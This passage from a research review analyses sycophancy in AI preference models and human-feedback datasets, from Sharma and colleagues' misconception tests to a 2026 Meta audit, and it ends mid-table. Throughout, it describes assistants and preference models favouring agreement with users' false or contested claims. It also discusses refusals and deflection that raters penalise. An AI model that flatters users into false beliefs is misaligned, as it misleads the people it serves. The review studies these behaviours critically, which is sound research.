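Sharma and colleagues gave the agreeing answers a large advantage. For each misconception, a helpful-only model wrote 4,096 agreeing answers, and the researchers kept the one that scored highest according to another preference model, which had been used to train the helpful-only model. The bare correction was the best of three stock phrases. For the explained corrections, the researchers give the prompt but don't describe any selection. Shapira and colleagues later used a more balanced design, with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt.

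The researchers wanted to know how robustly people and preference models prefer truth over convincing falsehoods. They suggest that the selected answers may resemble what a highly capable but sycophantic model would write. That is a good reason to use especially convincing agreeing answers, but it makes the result a stress test, and the preference model could choose ordinary agreeing answers much less often.

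A rough calculation shows how much lower. If the scores of the 4,096 answers follow a bell curve, the best one is about 3.6 standard deviations above the average. The scoring model and the selecting model are different, so only part of this advantage carries over, and how much depends on how closely their scores for these answers are correlated. The figures in the table come from working backwards from the 45%, assuming that the misconceptions in the hardest level are all alike and that agreeing and correcting answers have equally variable scores.

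| Correlation between the two preference models | Win rate of the selected agreeing answer | Win rate of a typical agreeing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 8% |

The correlations are invented, and real scores may not follow a bell curve, especially at the extremes. But two preference models from the same company probably give similar scores to many answers, so the first row is the least likely of the three.

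Training selects responses in a similar way, so persuasive agreements may become more common as training continues. However, training would also improve the model's corrections, and this experiment improved only the agreements. A fairer test of what training rewards would compare the best of 4,096 agreements with the best of 4,096 corrections.

The 45% also applies only when the user states a false belief, the belief is among the most plausible on the list, and the preference model chooses between a polished defence of it and an ordinary refutation. Most requests to an assistant don't contain a false belief.

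### Agreement or ignorance

A preference model can choose a false answer because the answer agrees with the user or because the model can't distinguish it from a true one. Removing the user's opinion should make the model switch to the correction in the first case, but not in the second.

Sharma and colleagues did not include prompts without a stated opinion, so their 45% combines both causes. Ignorance probably contributes a lot at the hardest level, because the researchers defined difficulty by how plausible Claude 2 rated the statements, and the preference model used to train Claude 2 may well have had similar gaps. If it could not distinguish which of two confident paragraphs about catalysts was true, it would pick the false one about half the time, regardless of what the user believed.

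Fein and colleagues separated the two causes in newer preference models. They used questions with known answers, such as school mathematics and general knowledge, and kept only those where the preference model scored the correct option highest when the user suggested nothing. They then added a suggestion from the user to the same questions. None of the candidate answers included an explanation, so none had that advantage.

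| Preference model | Chose the user's answer when it was wrong | Chose the user's answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (the older model) | 63% | 60% |

Without the suggestion, the first column of percentages would be 0% and the second 100%, because of how the researchers chose the questions. Adding a wrong suggestion made every model misrank some answers it had ranked correctly before. This is better evidence of a causal effect of agreement than the misconception test, because the question and the model's knowledge stayed the same.

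The second column shows that agreement doesn't account for every change. DeBERTa chose the right answer only 60% of the time when the user suggested it, though it had chosen that answer on all of these questions without a suggestion. Any added text seems to disturb its scores, so part of its 63% is probably instability. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always chose the right answer when the user suggested it, but chose the user's wrong answer 58% of the time, so agreement is the more convincing explanation for that model.

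These percentages can't be compared directly with the 45%, because the questions, answers and preference models are all different. Fein and colleagues also excluded the questions that a model got wrong by itself, while Sharma and colleagues kept the statements that were hardest for Claude 2. The later experiment shows that a preference model that gets a question right by itself can still give a higher score to the user's mistake, but not whether the model learned this from human raters.

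### What the crowdworkers chose

Sharma and colleagues also tested people, because the remedy depends on what people prefer. Collecting more human choices should improve the preference model if raters reliably choose the truthful answer, but it may reproduce the problem if they don't.

Five crowdworkers judged each misconception, making 1,330 choices in total. Each saw the user's message, the persuasive agreement and the explained correction, and picked the answer they thought was better. They did not judge the bare correction, so there is no human figure to compare with the 95%. The workers had passed two rounds of screening but received minimal instructions, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

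The crowdworkers usually preferred the explained correction, but less often as the misconceptions became harder. Sharma and colleagues take this trend as evidence that Claude 2's probabilities roughly reflect what people find difficult. They do not give percentages for each difficulty level, but the marks on the vertical axis of their plot stop at 40%, which fits their description of the agreeing answer as a minority choice.

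They plotted how often a single crowdworker chose the agreeing answer (the average) and how often at least three of the five did (the majority vote). Voting can remove many mistakes if people make them independently. If each worker has a 30% chance of choosing the agreeing answer, a majority of five will choose it only 16% of the time. At 40%, the majority will choose it 32% of the time, and at 50%, voting makes no difference.

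Voting also can't correct a mistake that all five workers share, such as believing a popular myth about sugar. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's judgements as one way to improve preference models, but their results on harder misconceptions made them doubt that non-expert feedback alone could eliminate sycophancy.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether people like being agreed with. The crowdworkers had not written the messages, so a sycophantic response agreed with them only if they already held the misconception. Sharma and colleagues describe the task as a test of whether independent people can distinguish convincing arguments for the truth from those for a falsehood. A worker who falls for the story about NASA's filters has made a factual mistake that may have had nothing to do with flattery.

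The researchers expected this arrangement to make the human judgements more reliable. The HH-RLHF raters judged replies to their own messages, so they might well have chosen the agreeing answer more often than these crowdworkers did. But the HH-RLHF raters could look things up, and they rarely had to judge an answer that had been selected as the best of 4,096.

### Choosing from a model told to deceive

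The last part of the experiment tested how well the Claude 2 preference model could find a truthful answer among many deceptive ones. Sharma and colleagues again instructed the helpful-only model to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 answers to each misconception. Some of the answers refuted the misconception anyway. This time, the Claude 2 preference model picked the answer it rated best, and Claude 2 checked whether that answer clearly refuted the misconception.

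Over the whole set, selecting answers with this preference model reduced sycophancy, even when the answers came from a deceptive model. The more answers it had to choose from, the more often it chose a truthful one.

On the 33 hardest misconceptions, however, about 75% of the Claude 2 preference model's choices were still sycophantic. The researchers compared it with an ideal judge that always picks a truthful answer if there is one. About 25% of the ideal judge's choices were sycophantic, because for roughly 8 of the 33 misconceptions, none of the 4,096 answers clearly refuted the misconception. For the other 25 or so, which had at least one truthful answer, the preference model chose a truthful answer about 8 times and a sycophantic one about 17 times.

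This gap of 50 percentage points exaggerates how strongly the preference model prefers false answers. The ideal judge needs only one truthful answer in 4,096, however badly written, while the preference model's scores also depend on quality. If 5% of the answers to a misconception were truthful, a judge that ignored truthfulness would pick a truthful one about 5% of the time. A preference model that did so 25% of the time would be strongly favouring truthful answers, yet it would still score far below the ideal judge. Interpreting the gap therefore depends heavily on the number of truthful answers in each sample, which Sharma and colleagues do not report for the hardest level.

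The definition of sycophancy also raises both figures. Claude 2 judged only whether an answer clearly and undeniably refuted the claim, so evasive answers and answers that gave both sides counted as sycophantic. So did accurate answers to any statements on the list that were actually true.

Results from a third judge are better evidence that the preference model sometimes ranked other qualities above truth. The researchers used the same Claude 2 preference model but began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for a purely factual assessment and the assistant agrees to give one. The model then chose sycophantic answers less often across the whole set of misconceptions. The added text contained no facts about the sun or catalysts, so in at least some cases the model already had the information it needed to identify the truthful answer but had scored the sycophantic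 one higher.

Besides asking for accuracy, the added text warned that the user's beliefs might be mistaken and asked for a correction if they were. Since all 266 statements were supposed to be false, a preference model could have improved just as much by scoring every contradiction higher as by distinguishing true from false more accurately. Telling these apart would require a matching set of true statements, where the right answer is to agree.

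## Agreement, validation and warmth beside other features in later datasets

In the 2023 regression on HH-RLHF, agreement with the user had the largest effect of any labelled quality on crowdworkers' choices, at 6 percentage points. Later studies measured other qualities in other datasets and found the largest effects for formatting, direct answers and refusals, some of them several times the size of the effect of anything resembling agreement. Emotional support and warmth make an answer more likely to be preferred in some datasets and less likely in others. Most of these studies cover advice, opinion and casual chat rather than questions with correct answers, so they can show how agreement compares with style, but not whether it outweighs truth.

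### Finding features without a list

Sharma and colleagues could measure only the qualities on their list. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-step method that needs no list, and applies it to seven preference datasets.

1. An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. The researchers subtract the numbers for one answer from those for the other.
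2. They train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds each difference from a few reusable features. Each dataset gets 32 features, and a typical pair uses about four.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the answers. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match its values.
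4. A logistic regression estimates how well each remaining feature predicts people's choices when the difference in length is held constant.

The last step uses the formula

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta D + \gamma x)$$

where $D$ is 1 if the feature is stronger in answer A and 0 if it is stronger in answer B, and $x$ is the difference in word count. The *change in win rate* is the predicted chance with $D = 1$ minus the predicted chance with $D = 0$, averaged over the pairs.

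This measure covers the full difference between having less of a feature and having more. The 2023 effects start from 50%, so they need to be doubled to be comparable with these.

The features seem to capture at least some of people's real reasons for their choices. Annotators for one dataset had written explanations of their choices, which the method never used. About 60% of these explanations matched one of the features active in the pair being explained, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

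### Agreement beside format and refusal

No feature in the seven datasets has a description that mentions flattery or agreement with the user. The table shows the strongest features in five of the datasets and those closest to agreement, validation or warmth. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between answers from two models. PRISM and Community Alignment asked people to hold conversations about values, and the Reddit data use upvotes on comments.

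| Dataset | Among the largest changes in win rate | Closest to agreement, validation or warmth |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection −14; helping with violent or illegal requests −14 | Substantive advice instead of brief, enthusiastic affirmation +6; affirmation or good wishes 0 |
| PRISM | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement +44; only "yes" −32 | General emotional support instead of practical advice +7; an unequivocal yes +3 |
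| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists −48; direct, practical suggestions +36 | Optimism without critique +12; focus on emotions and empathy −5 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refusal −31; headings, lists and bold text +19 | No pleasantries or commentary +5 |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice +31; long explanation or anecdote +29 | Encouragement or anecdotes instead of guidance +10; cautionary and corrective advice 0 |

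Some of the smaller numbers may be noise. In PRISM, for example, only 13 of the 23 features were statistically significant predictors of choices.

The 2023 estimate for agreement is 12 points on this scale, close to the top of the HH-RLHF row. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the more agreeable answer won 58.8% of the HH-RLHF pairs that differed in agreeableness, which equals 17.6 points, more than any feature in that row. The comparison is rough because Movva and colleagues adjusted only for length, the 2023 regression adjusted for its other labels, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues adjusted for nothing. Still, agreement looks like a strong feature compared with others in HH-RLHF.

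Those standards are low compared with the other four datasets, where the leading feature changes the win rate by 31 to 48 points. An effect of 12 points would be less than half as large. On Chatbot Arena, a rater who sees a refusal nearly always has a stronger reason to choose the other answer than whether it agrees with them.

Agreement also fares poorly with raters when it replaces content. PRISM participants strongly disliked answers consisting only of "yes", and HH-RLHF crowdworkers preferred substantive advice to enthusiastic affirmation. Answer A in the bakery example contained both affirmation and substance, and these results suggest that its list of permits and ovens helped it more than "Yes, it's a good plan" did.

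### Why the method can miss agreement

The absence of an agreement feature is weaker evidence than it seems, because the autoencoder is given only the answers, and whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user believes. The same answer, "Yes, opening the bakery is a good plan", agrees with a user who likes the idea and contradicts one who has just called it reckless. The method can detect optimism or the word "yes", but it can't directly detect whether an answer matches the user's opinion.

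Movva and colleagues tested whether including the prompt improved predictions of preferences. They measured predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding terms that combine the prompt with the answers raised the average AUC only from 0.717 to 0.726, but raised it from 0.647 to 0.674 for HH-RLHF. How answers relate to prompts therefore affects choices in that dataset, possibly through agreement, relevance or both.

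The features explain some datasets much better than others. The researchers trained a preference model on each dataset and compared its predictions with those from the features alone. The features achieved 93% of the preference model's improvement over guessing on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, where preferences that the method didn't find could account for much of the difference.

The Chatbot Arena result is more informative because the preference model takes the user's message as input, so it could learn to reward agreement if that helped predict votes. It predicted votes only slightly better than features that can't represent agreement directly. This makes a large, widespread effect of agreement unlikely in these conversations, unless agreement is closely correlated with one of those features. Agreement could still have a large effect on the votes of the few users who state an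 opinion, since that would barely change the overall accuracy.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers because correctness might dominate people's choices on them and embeddings are unlikely to represent it. Their method therefore does not measure truthfulness or compare it with agreement, which was the central comparison in the 2023 result.

They do identify one feature, a critical stance that emphasises harms and negative consequences, as "anti-sycophantic". Reddit users prefer answers with it, while Community Alignment annotators prefer answers without it. But the criticism is of the topic, not necessarily of the user. For example, an answer that dwells on the dangers of nuclear power would please a user who opposes nuclear power.

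### Length, politeness and machine judges

Because this method adjusts for length, its tables leave out the preference for longer responses, one of the best-known preferences. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring the personality traits that preference data encourage, includes length. Its "strength" score is positive when people favour a trait and negative when they disfavour it.

| Trait | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
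|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| More concise | −0.29 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| More polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

In MultiPref, which combines votes from experts and non-experts, the preference for verbosity is more than twice as strong as the preference for politeness. In PRISM, it is nearly twice as strong. On Chatbot Arena, politeness makes almost no difference. These scores show the order of the two traits within each dataset, but they can't be placed in the earlier table because they aren't changes in win rate.

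Developers also use language models as judges instead of people, and the models' preferences differ a little from human ones. Earlier comparisons, such as *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li and colleagues, 2024), examined factors chosen by hand. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) instead adopted the autoencoder method and the length-controlled change in win rate. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The models matched the human choice about 70% of the time and one another about 82%.

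One of their features separates answers that frame a situation as a chance for growth and resilience from answers that focus on emotions, empathy or spirituality. People and models both preferred the emotional framing, but the change in win rate was at least seven points larger for the models. Replacing human raters with these models could therefore increase the reward for empathy. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about six points less favourable than people to answers that fulfilled harmful requests. Neither result shows that the models reward agreement more than people do, since an empathetic answer can disagree with the user.

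### Validation in requests for personal advice

Emotional support matters more when people ask about their own lives. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, looked for it in 1,404 personal-advice queries: 946 from PRISM, 359 from LMSYS (a collection of conversations with chatbots) and 99 from UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from an AI model instead of people. They compared the preferred and dispreferred answers on four behaviours from ELEPHANT, their framework for measuring how far an answer protects the user's self-image:

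- **Emotional validation** reassures the user and offers empathy without criticism.
- **Indirect language** hedges, or makes suggestions instead of giving instructions.
- **Indirect action** recommends coping or reflection that won't materially change the user's situation.
- **Accepting the framing** means taking the user's assumptions for granted.

GPT-4o marked each behaviour as present or absent. The preferred answers contained significantly more emotional validation and indirect language, but the researchers found no difference in indirect action or in accepting the framing.

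The behaviours that differed concern an answer's wording, and the other two concern its advice. In the bakery example, either answer could have opened with "It's exciting that you're following your dream", which is emotional validation. Accepting the framing is closer to agreement. Answer A accepts it by moving straight to permits and ovens, while Answer B questions whether the user should quit at all. These results give some evidence that people reward a kind tone, but none that they reward going along with a bad plan.

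The null result for framing is not strong evidence that raters are indifferent to it, though, because they can only show a preference when one answer accepts the user's framing and the other doesn't. Cheng and colleagues found that eight models accepted the user's framing 90% of the time on a separate set of advice questions. If each answer in the preference data independently accepted the framing at that rate, the two answers would differ in only 18% of pairs.

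Their main text reports which differences are significant and plots their sizes without giving the numbers, so the next table shows what the test could have detected. The calculation uses the rates from the eight models and assumes one pair of answers per query. It also assumes that when only one answer shows a behaviour, raters choose that answer 56% of the time, as the 2023 crowdworkers did for agreement.

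| Behaviour | Rate in the eight models | Expected difference between preferred and dispreferred answers | Smallest significant difference | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 76% | 4.4 points | 3.2 points | Higher in preferred |
| Indirect language | 87% | 2.7 points | 2.5 points | Higher in preferred |
| Indirect action | 53% | 6.0 points | 3.7 points | No difference found |
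| Accepting the framing | 90% | 2.2 points | 2.2 points | No difference found |

A 6-point preference for accepting the framing would have had only about an even chance of reaching significance. A preference of the same size for indirect action would probably have been detected, so the lack of a difference there is more informative. The models behind the preference data are older and may show these behaviours at different rates, but any behaviour that nearly every answer shares is hard to test with existing pairs.

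The positive results come from a comparison of averages, which doesn't separate the effect of validation from that of length. Longer answers have more room for sympathy and hedging, and raters in PRISM, which supplied two-thirds of the queries, clearly preferred verbose answers. The length-controlled result for PRISM, a 7-point change in win rate for emotional support over practical advice, suggests that length may not explain the whole effect, although that feature covers all of the dataset's subjective conversations, not just personal advice.

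The preference for indirect language can be reconciled with the autoencoder results, in which raters disfavor uncertain answers in HH-RLHF and PRISM and cautious, noncommittal ones on Chatbot Arena. Those features mostly describe answers that hedge instead of answering. "You might want to keep your job for a few months" is indirect but still gives advice, so raters could easily like it and dislike "I'm not sure, it depends on many things".

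### Why preferred answers can also be less warm

In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion about warmth. They scored hundreds of thousands of answers from five preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM and UltraFeedback, for how human they sounded. On average, the preferred answers sounded less human, less warm and more socially distant.

Their measure uses GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to estimate how likely a text is after different opening words:

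$$T(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{"He said" or "She said"} + s)}{P(\text{"It said"} + s)}$$

A greeting such as "Hello!" gets a positive score because it is attributed to people more often than to things, while computer code gets a negative score. For warmth, the researchers replaced the openings with ones that contrast speakers such as a friend or mentor with speakers such as a stranger or enemy. Only the first 300 characters of each answer are scored.

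The differences were small. The largest was in PRISM, where the ratio inside the logarithm was about 4% lower for preferred answers. The paper's worked example gives preferred answers the higher score, which contradicts its conclusion, so the two labels are presumably swapped. The 4% is a difference in GPT-2's estimates and can't be converted into a chance of being chosen.

Differences in topic can explain part of the conflict between this result and the finding on emotional validation. A friendly preamble gets in the way when someone asks for a server configuration. Suppose people choose the warmer answer 55% of the time in personal advice, which makes up 5% of a dataset, and 48% of the time elsewhere. The warmer answer then wins just over 48% of all pairs, so an analysis of the whole dataset would show a dislike of warmth.

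It can't be the full explanation, however. When Cheng and colleagues sorted the LMSYS conversations by topic, the preferred answers were less human-like within every topic, including life advice. In PRISM, the preferred answers to greetings were about 3% more human-like, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Human-like tone and emotional validation also measure different things. Human-like tone is largely about how the assistant presents itself, and answers that score high on it tend to use "I" and conversational phrases. Emotional validation is about the user, so an answer can validate without suggesting that the assistant has feelings, as in "It's completely understandable to feel anxious". "I can imagine that feeling" does both. One participant in a follow-up experiment objected to an AI "implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things". A rater with this view could,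 without contradiction, prefer validation and still reject answers that sound too human.

Refusals may account for some of raters' apparent dislike of human-like tone. The paper's examples of dispreferred answers include a request for more context and a statement that the assistant has no definitive view on a complex issue. Both are in the first person, so they tend to score as human-like, but a rater could reject them for failing to answer. In the autoencoder results, raters strongly disfavored such answers in several of the same datasets.

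In the follow-up experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on 500 pairs in which people had preferred the less human-like answer. Participants then compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts where the retrained model sounded clearly less human. They preferred the retrained model on 40% of prompts and the original on 36%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Among the prompts where they preferred one model, they chose the retrained model about 53% of the time, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 58%. This small lead may not come from tone, because participants who chose the retrained model often praised its answers as more concise or informative.

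## The 2026 Meta audit: agreement when the user is right and when the user is wrong

The studies of later datasets compared agreement with format, refusals and warmth, but did not record whether the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta did record this, in a preprint dated October 2026. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim. This let them test whether raters still favour agreement when the user is wrong, which was not possible with the 2023 regression because it had no interaction term.

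The 2026 Meta audit concludes that raters' preference for agreement is weak and mostly appears where agreeing is appropriate. The figures for Community Alignment largely support this, but in the other two datasets, raters also tended to choose answers that agreed with the user when the user was wrong.

### Grading the claim before the answer

Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a language model from Google, graded the conversations in three steps.

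1. It found the user's claims and gave each one a validity label.
2. It placed each answer's response to the claim on a seven-step scale: strong challenge (0), soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission, implicit validation and explicit validation (6).
3. Fixed rules combined the two labels. Failing to challenge a claim that needed correction counted as *inappropriate agreement*, and strongly challenging a valid claim counted as *inappropriate pushback*.

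| Validity label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Accurate and well supported | The Earth orbits the Sun |
| Partially valid | Some truth, but missing an important qualification | Cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet |
| Invalid | Factually wrong | The Great Wall of China is visible from space |
| Unsupported | Could be tested, but lacks good evidence | Turmeric cures arthritis |
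| Contested | Experts or reasonable people disagree | Remote work is more productive |
| Religious or value-based | Evidence can't settle it | A claim grounded in faith |
| Unverifiable | Concerns the user's own experience | My boss yelled at me today |

In the bakery example, the grader would probably label "It's a good plan" as unsupported. Answer A would score 6 for explicit validation and count as inappropriate agreement, while Answer B would score 0 or 1.

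The researchers compared the grader's labels with human labels on two sets of answers. For the first set, three people labelled 299 answers for inappropriate agreement, then discussed the conflicting cases and settled their labels. The grader matched the majority on 275 answers and flagged the other 24 as inappropriate agreement when the majority had not. It therefore found every case the majority had identified, but the majority disagreed with about 15% of its flags. On the second set, 99 answers that the researchers had kept out of the grader's instructions, it matched the experts' agreed label 92.9% of the time.

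These tests show that the grader can judge a single answer fairly well, but the main results depend on the harder judgement of which of two answers agrees more with the user. In most of its mistakes on the 99 answers, the grader confused neighbouring types, such as implicit and explicit validation, and this can turn a tie into a win for one side.

### The overall margins

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the chosen answer with the rejected one in each pair. Community Alignment's annotators picked one answer out of four, so the researchers turned each choice into three pairs. The last column excludes ties.

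| Dataset | Chosen answer agrees more | Equal | Chosen answer agrees less | Win–loss margin | Wins for the more agreeable answer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52.5% |

HH-RLHF has a higher margin than Chatbot Arena only because it has fewer ties. When one answer agreed with the user more than the other, it won about 59% of the time in both datasets. Community Alignment's margin is small partly because it has many ties, but its raters also had a weaker preference for the more agreeable answer when the two differed.

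The researchers also report that annotators in Community Alignment chose the single most agreeable of the four answers 5.3% of the time. How strongly this counts against a preference for agreeable answers depends on how many sets of four had a single most agreeable answer. If 21% of the sets did, annotators choosing at random would also have picked it 5.3% of the time.

These shares are not adjusted for length, detail or writing quality. This is a particular problem on Chatbot Arena, where the two answers usually come from different models. If the better model also tends to agree more, its other strengths will make agreement look popular.

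Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, regraded many of the same pairs. Any two of the three graders gave the same verdict (first answer, second answer or tie) on only 54% to 61% of pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, compared with about 35% by chance. Each grader still found a positive margin in every dataset: 7.1% to 10.6% in HH-RLHF, 8.6% to 10.2% in Chatbot Arena and 1.5% to 3.4% in Community Alignment.

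As with GPT-4's labels in the 2023 regression, random mistakes would make the preference look smaller than it is. If 20% of the grader's verdicts on differing pairs were wrong, the observed 59% would correspond to a real win rate of about 65%. Mistakes shared by the graders are a bigger worry because they could move the margin in either direction. For example, all three graders might rate a fuller and friendlier answer as more validating.

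### When the user is right

Whether the user's claim is true is a confounder, because raters who care only about accuracy will choose the agreeing answer whenever the user is right. Comparing the two answers cannot remove this confounder unless someone also labels the claim as true or false.

The next table gives the margins for different kinds of claim. The researchers report only slices with more than 100 pairs.

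| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, factual | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1% | +12.1% | −3.2% |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |
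| Unsupported, about the user's own character or abilities | too few | too few | −7.7% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, the margins on valid claims are among the highest, and the dataset has more valid claims than Chatbot Arena. Some of HH-RLHF's +10.6% must therefore come from raters choosing correct answers. This part of the signal is harmless in itself, and every earlier measure of agreement in HH-RLHF included it.

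However, valid claims can't account for the whole margin, because it is also positive for every other kind of claim in the HH-RLHF column. Contested claims are the most informative of these because a good answer to one, such as "remote work is more productive", presents the evidence on both sides. A rater who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer the answer that takes the user's side. Yet in HH-RLHF the margin on contested moral claims (+14.7%) is as high as on valid factual ones (+14.5%), and on Chatbot Arena it is the higher of the two.

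Raters may have had other reasons for these choices. An answer that declines to take a position can be vague, and HH-RLHF crowdworkers disliked uncertainty and deflection. The raters may also have shared the user's opinion, as Shapira and colleagues suggested.

### When the user is wrong

Invalid moral and interpersonal claims test sycophancy more directly. In one of the researchers' expert-labelled examples, a landlord has ignored black mould for six months, the user's daughter has fallen ill, and the user plans to open several accounts to destroy the landlord's ratings. The sycophantic answer offers sympathy and doesn't challenge the plan. The better answer is just as sympathetic but explains that honest reviews are legitimate and fake ones are not.

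On Chatbot Arena, the margin for such claims is +23.4%, the highest in the table. If ties are as common here as in the rest of that dataset, the more agreeable answer won about 74% of the pairs that weren't ties. The result is unlikely to be random variation, because even with only 101 pairs and no ties, the 95% interval would extend about 19 points either side and still exclude zero. But the highest margin among many slices of the data tends to overstate the real effect.

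The other two results in that row are much less certain. Distinguishing HH-RLHF's +3.4% from zero would take roughly 2,000 pairs with invalid claims, but only about 2,280 of its graded pairs involve a moral or interpersonal claim at all, valid or invalid. In Community Alignment, the American annotators' reportable slices contain 1,305 pairs with moral claims, and invalid claims did not reach the 100-pair threshold for reporting. If the other four countries are similar, the full slice of invalid moral claims has at most about 700 pairs, so the interval around −2.3% extends at least 4 points either side. Neither result shows that raters preferred or penalised agreement.

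Refusals probably explain some of the Chatbot Arena figure. Models often respond to dubious moral claims by refusing to help or by lecturing the user, and the grader could count either as a challenge. Movva and colleagues found that refusing lowered an answer's win rate on Chatbot Arena by 31 points. A voter who preferred a sympathetic answer to a refusal might well have preferred a tactful correction to both.

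The slices are also less precise than their names. Conversations contained between 2.1 and 2.5 claims on average and could cover several subjects, and the researchers gave each conversation the validity label of its worst claim. If a user misstated a fact about employment law and then made a reasonable complaint about a colleague, the conversation could count as an invalid moral one. Raters may then have preferred an answer because it took the complaint seriously.

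The American subset of Community Alignment also casts doubt on the idea that its annotators resist false claims. The margin was +10.1% on invalid factual claims, +7.2% on unsupported ones and +12.1% on partially valid ones, compared with +3.4% on valid ones. The three weakly supported slices together contain 618 pairs, and the more agreeable answer won about 61% of those that weren't ties. But the margin was −14.2% on contested claims about the user's own character or abilities. These slices are small, and many of their pairs come from the same choice, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, they suggest that the near-zero overall margin contains preferences in both directions.

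### Inappropriate agreement and inappropriate pushback

A high score on the seven-step scale isn't always a fault, so the audit also compared the answers using the yes-or-no labels for inappropriate agreement and inappropriate pushback. Most pairs were ties because both answers had the same label. The last column shows how often the faulty answer won when only one of the two was faulty.

| Fault and dataset | Only the chosen answer has it | Only the rejected answer has it | Wins for the faulty answer, without ties |
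|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate agreement, HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | 57.9% |
| Inappropriate agreement, Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | 55.3% |
| Inappropriate agreement, Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 50.4% |
| Inappropriate pushback, HH-RLHF | 5.9% | 8.5% | 41.0% |
| Inappropriate pushback, Chatbot Arena | 2.2% | 6.3% | 25.9% |
| Inappropriate pushback, Community Alignment | 1.1% | 1.7% | 39.3% |

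Bhattacharjee and colleagues report margins for inappropriate agreement of +2.3% in HH-RLHF, +2.0% in Chatbot Arena and +0.1% in Community Alignment. They take these small margins as a sign that the preference for agreement weakens when agreement is inappropriate. In HH-RLHF, the margin is small mostly because of ties, which made up between 80% and 87% of pairs in each of the three datasets. Among the HH-RLHF pairs that differed, the inappropriately agreeing answer won 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the more agreeable answer did in general (58.8%). The preference does weaken in Chatbot Arena, from 58.9% to 55.3%, and it disappears in Community Alignment.

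Inappropriate agreement is the audit's closest measure to what people ordinarily mean by sycophancy, so its figures are probably the most relevant. It has an advantage of about 8 points in HH-RLHF, 5 on Chatbot Arena and none in Community Alignment. These are associations, so they don't show that the agreement caused the preference. The grader also labels agreement inappropriate more readily than people do, so some of the preferred answers it labels this way were probably fine.

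Chatbot Arena voters disliked unwarranted challenges much more than they liked inappropriate agreement. When only one of two answers wrongly challenged the user, that answer won 26% of the time. This preference is reasonable, since the user was right. But a preference model that learns to avoid all challenges, not just mistaken ones, could still make an assistant sycophantic.

The default grader found inappropriate agreement in 42% of the answers from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but only 15% to 20% of pairs contained one answer with this fault and one without. Roughly a third of pairs were therefore ties in which both answers had it. Raters could not choose a good correction in those pairs, so a preference model cannot learn from them that people would have liked one.

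### Users who don't want to be corrected

The grader also recorded how open the user seemed to feedback. Users with low openness sounded defensive, asked for validation or treated the matter as settled, while those with high openness invited criticism or asked a genuine question.

Raters favoured agreement most in conversations with low openness. On valid claims, the margins were +19.3% in HH-RLHF, +21.8% in Chatbot Arena and +8.6% in Community Alignment. The margins on contested claims were similar, at +19.5%, +18.8% and +6.2% respectively. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the person who sounded defensive usually also chose the preferred answer, so users who had asked for validation could reward answers that gave it.

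The researchers report high-openness margins for both valid and invalid claims, which allows a rough comparison of agreement with accuracy. Suppose raters give one fixed bonus for agreement and another for accuracy. On valid claims, the agreeing answer is also the accurate one, so the margin is the sum of the two bonuses. On invalid claims, the margin is the agreement bonus minus the accuracy bonus. The agreement bonus is therefore half the sum of the two margins, and the accuracy bonus is half their difference.

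| Conversations with high openness | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
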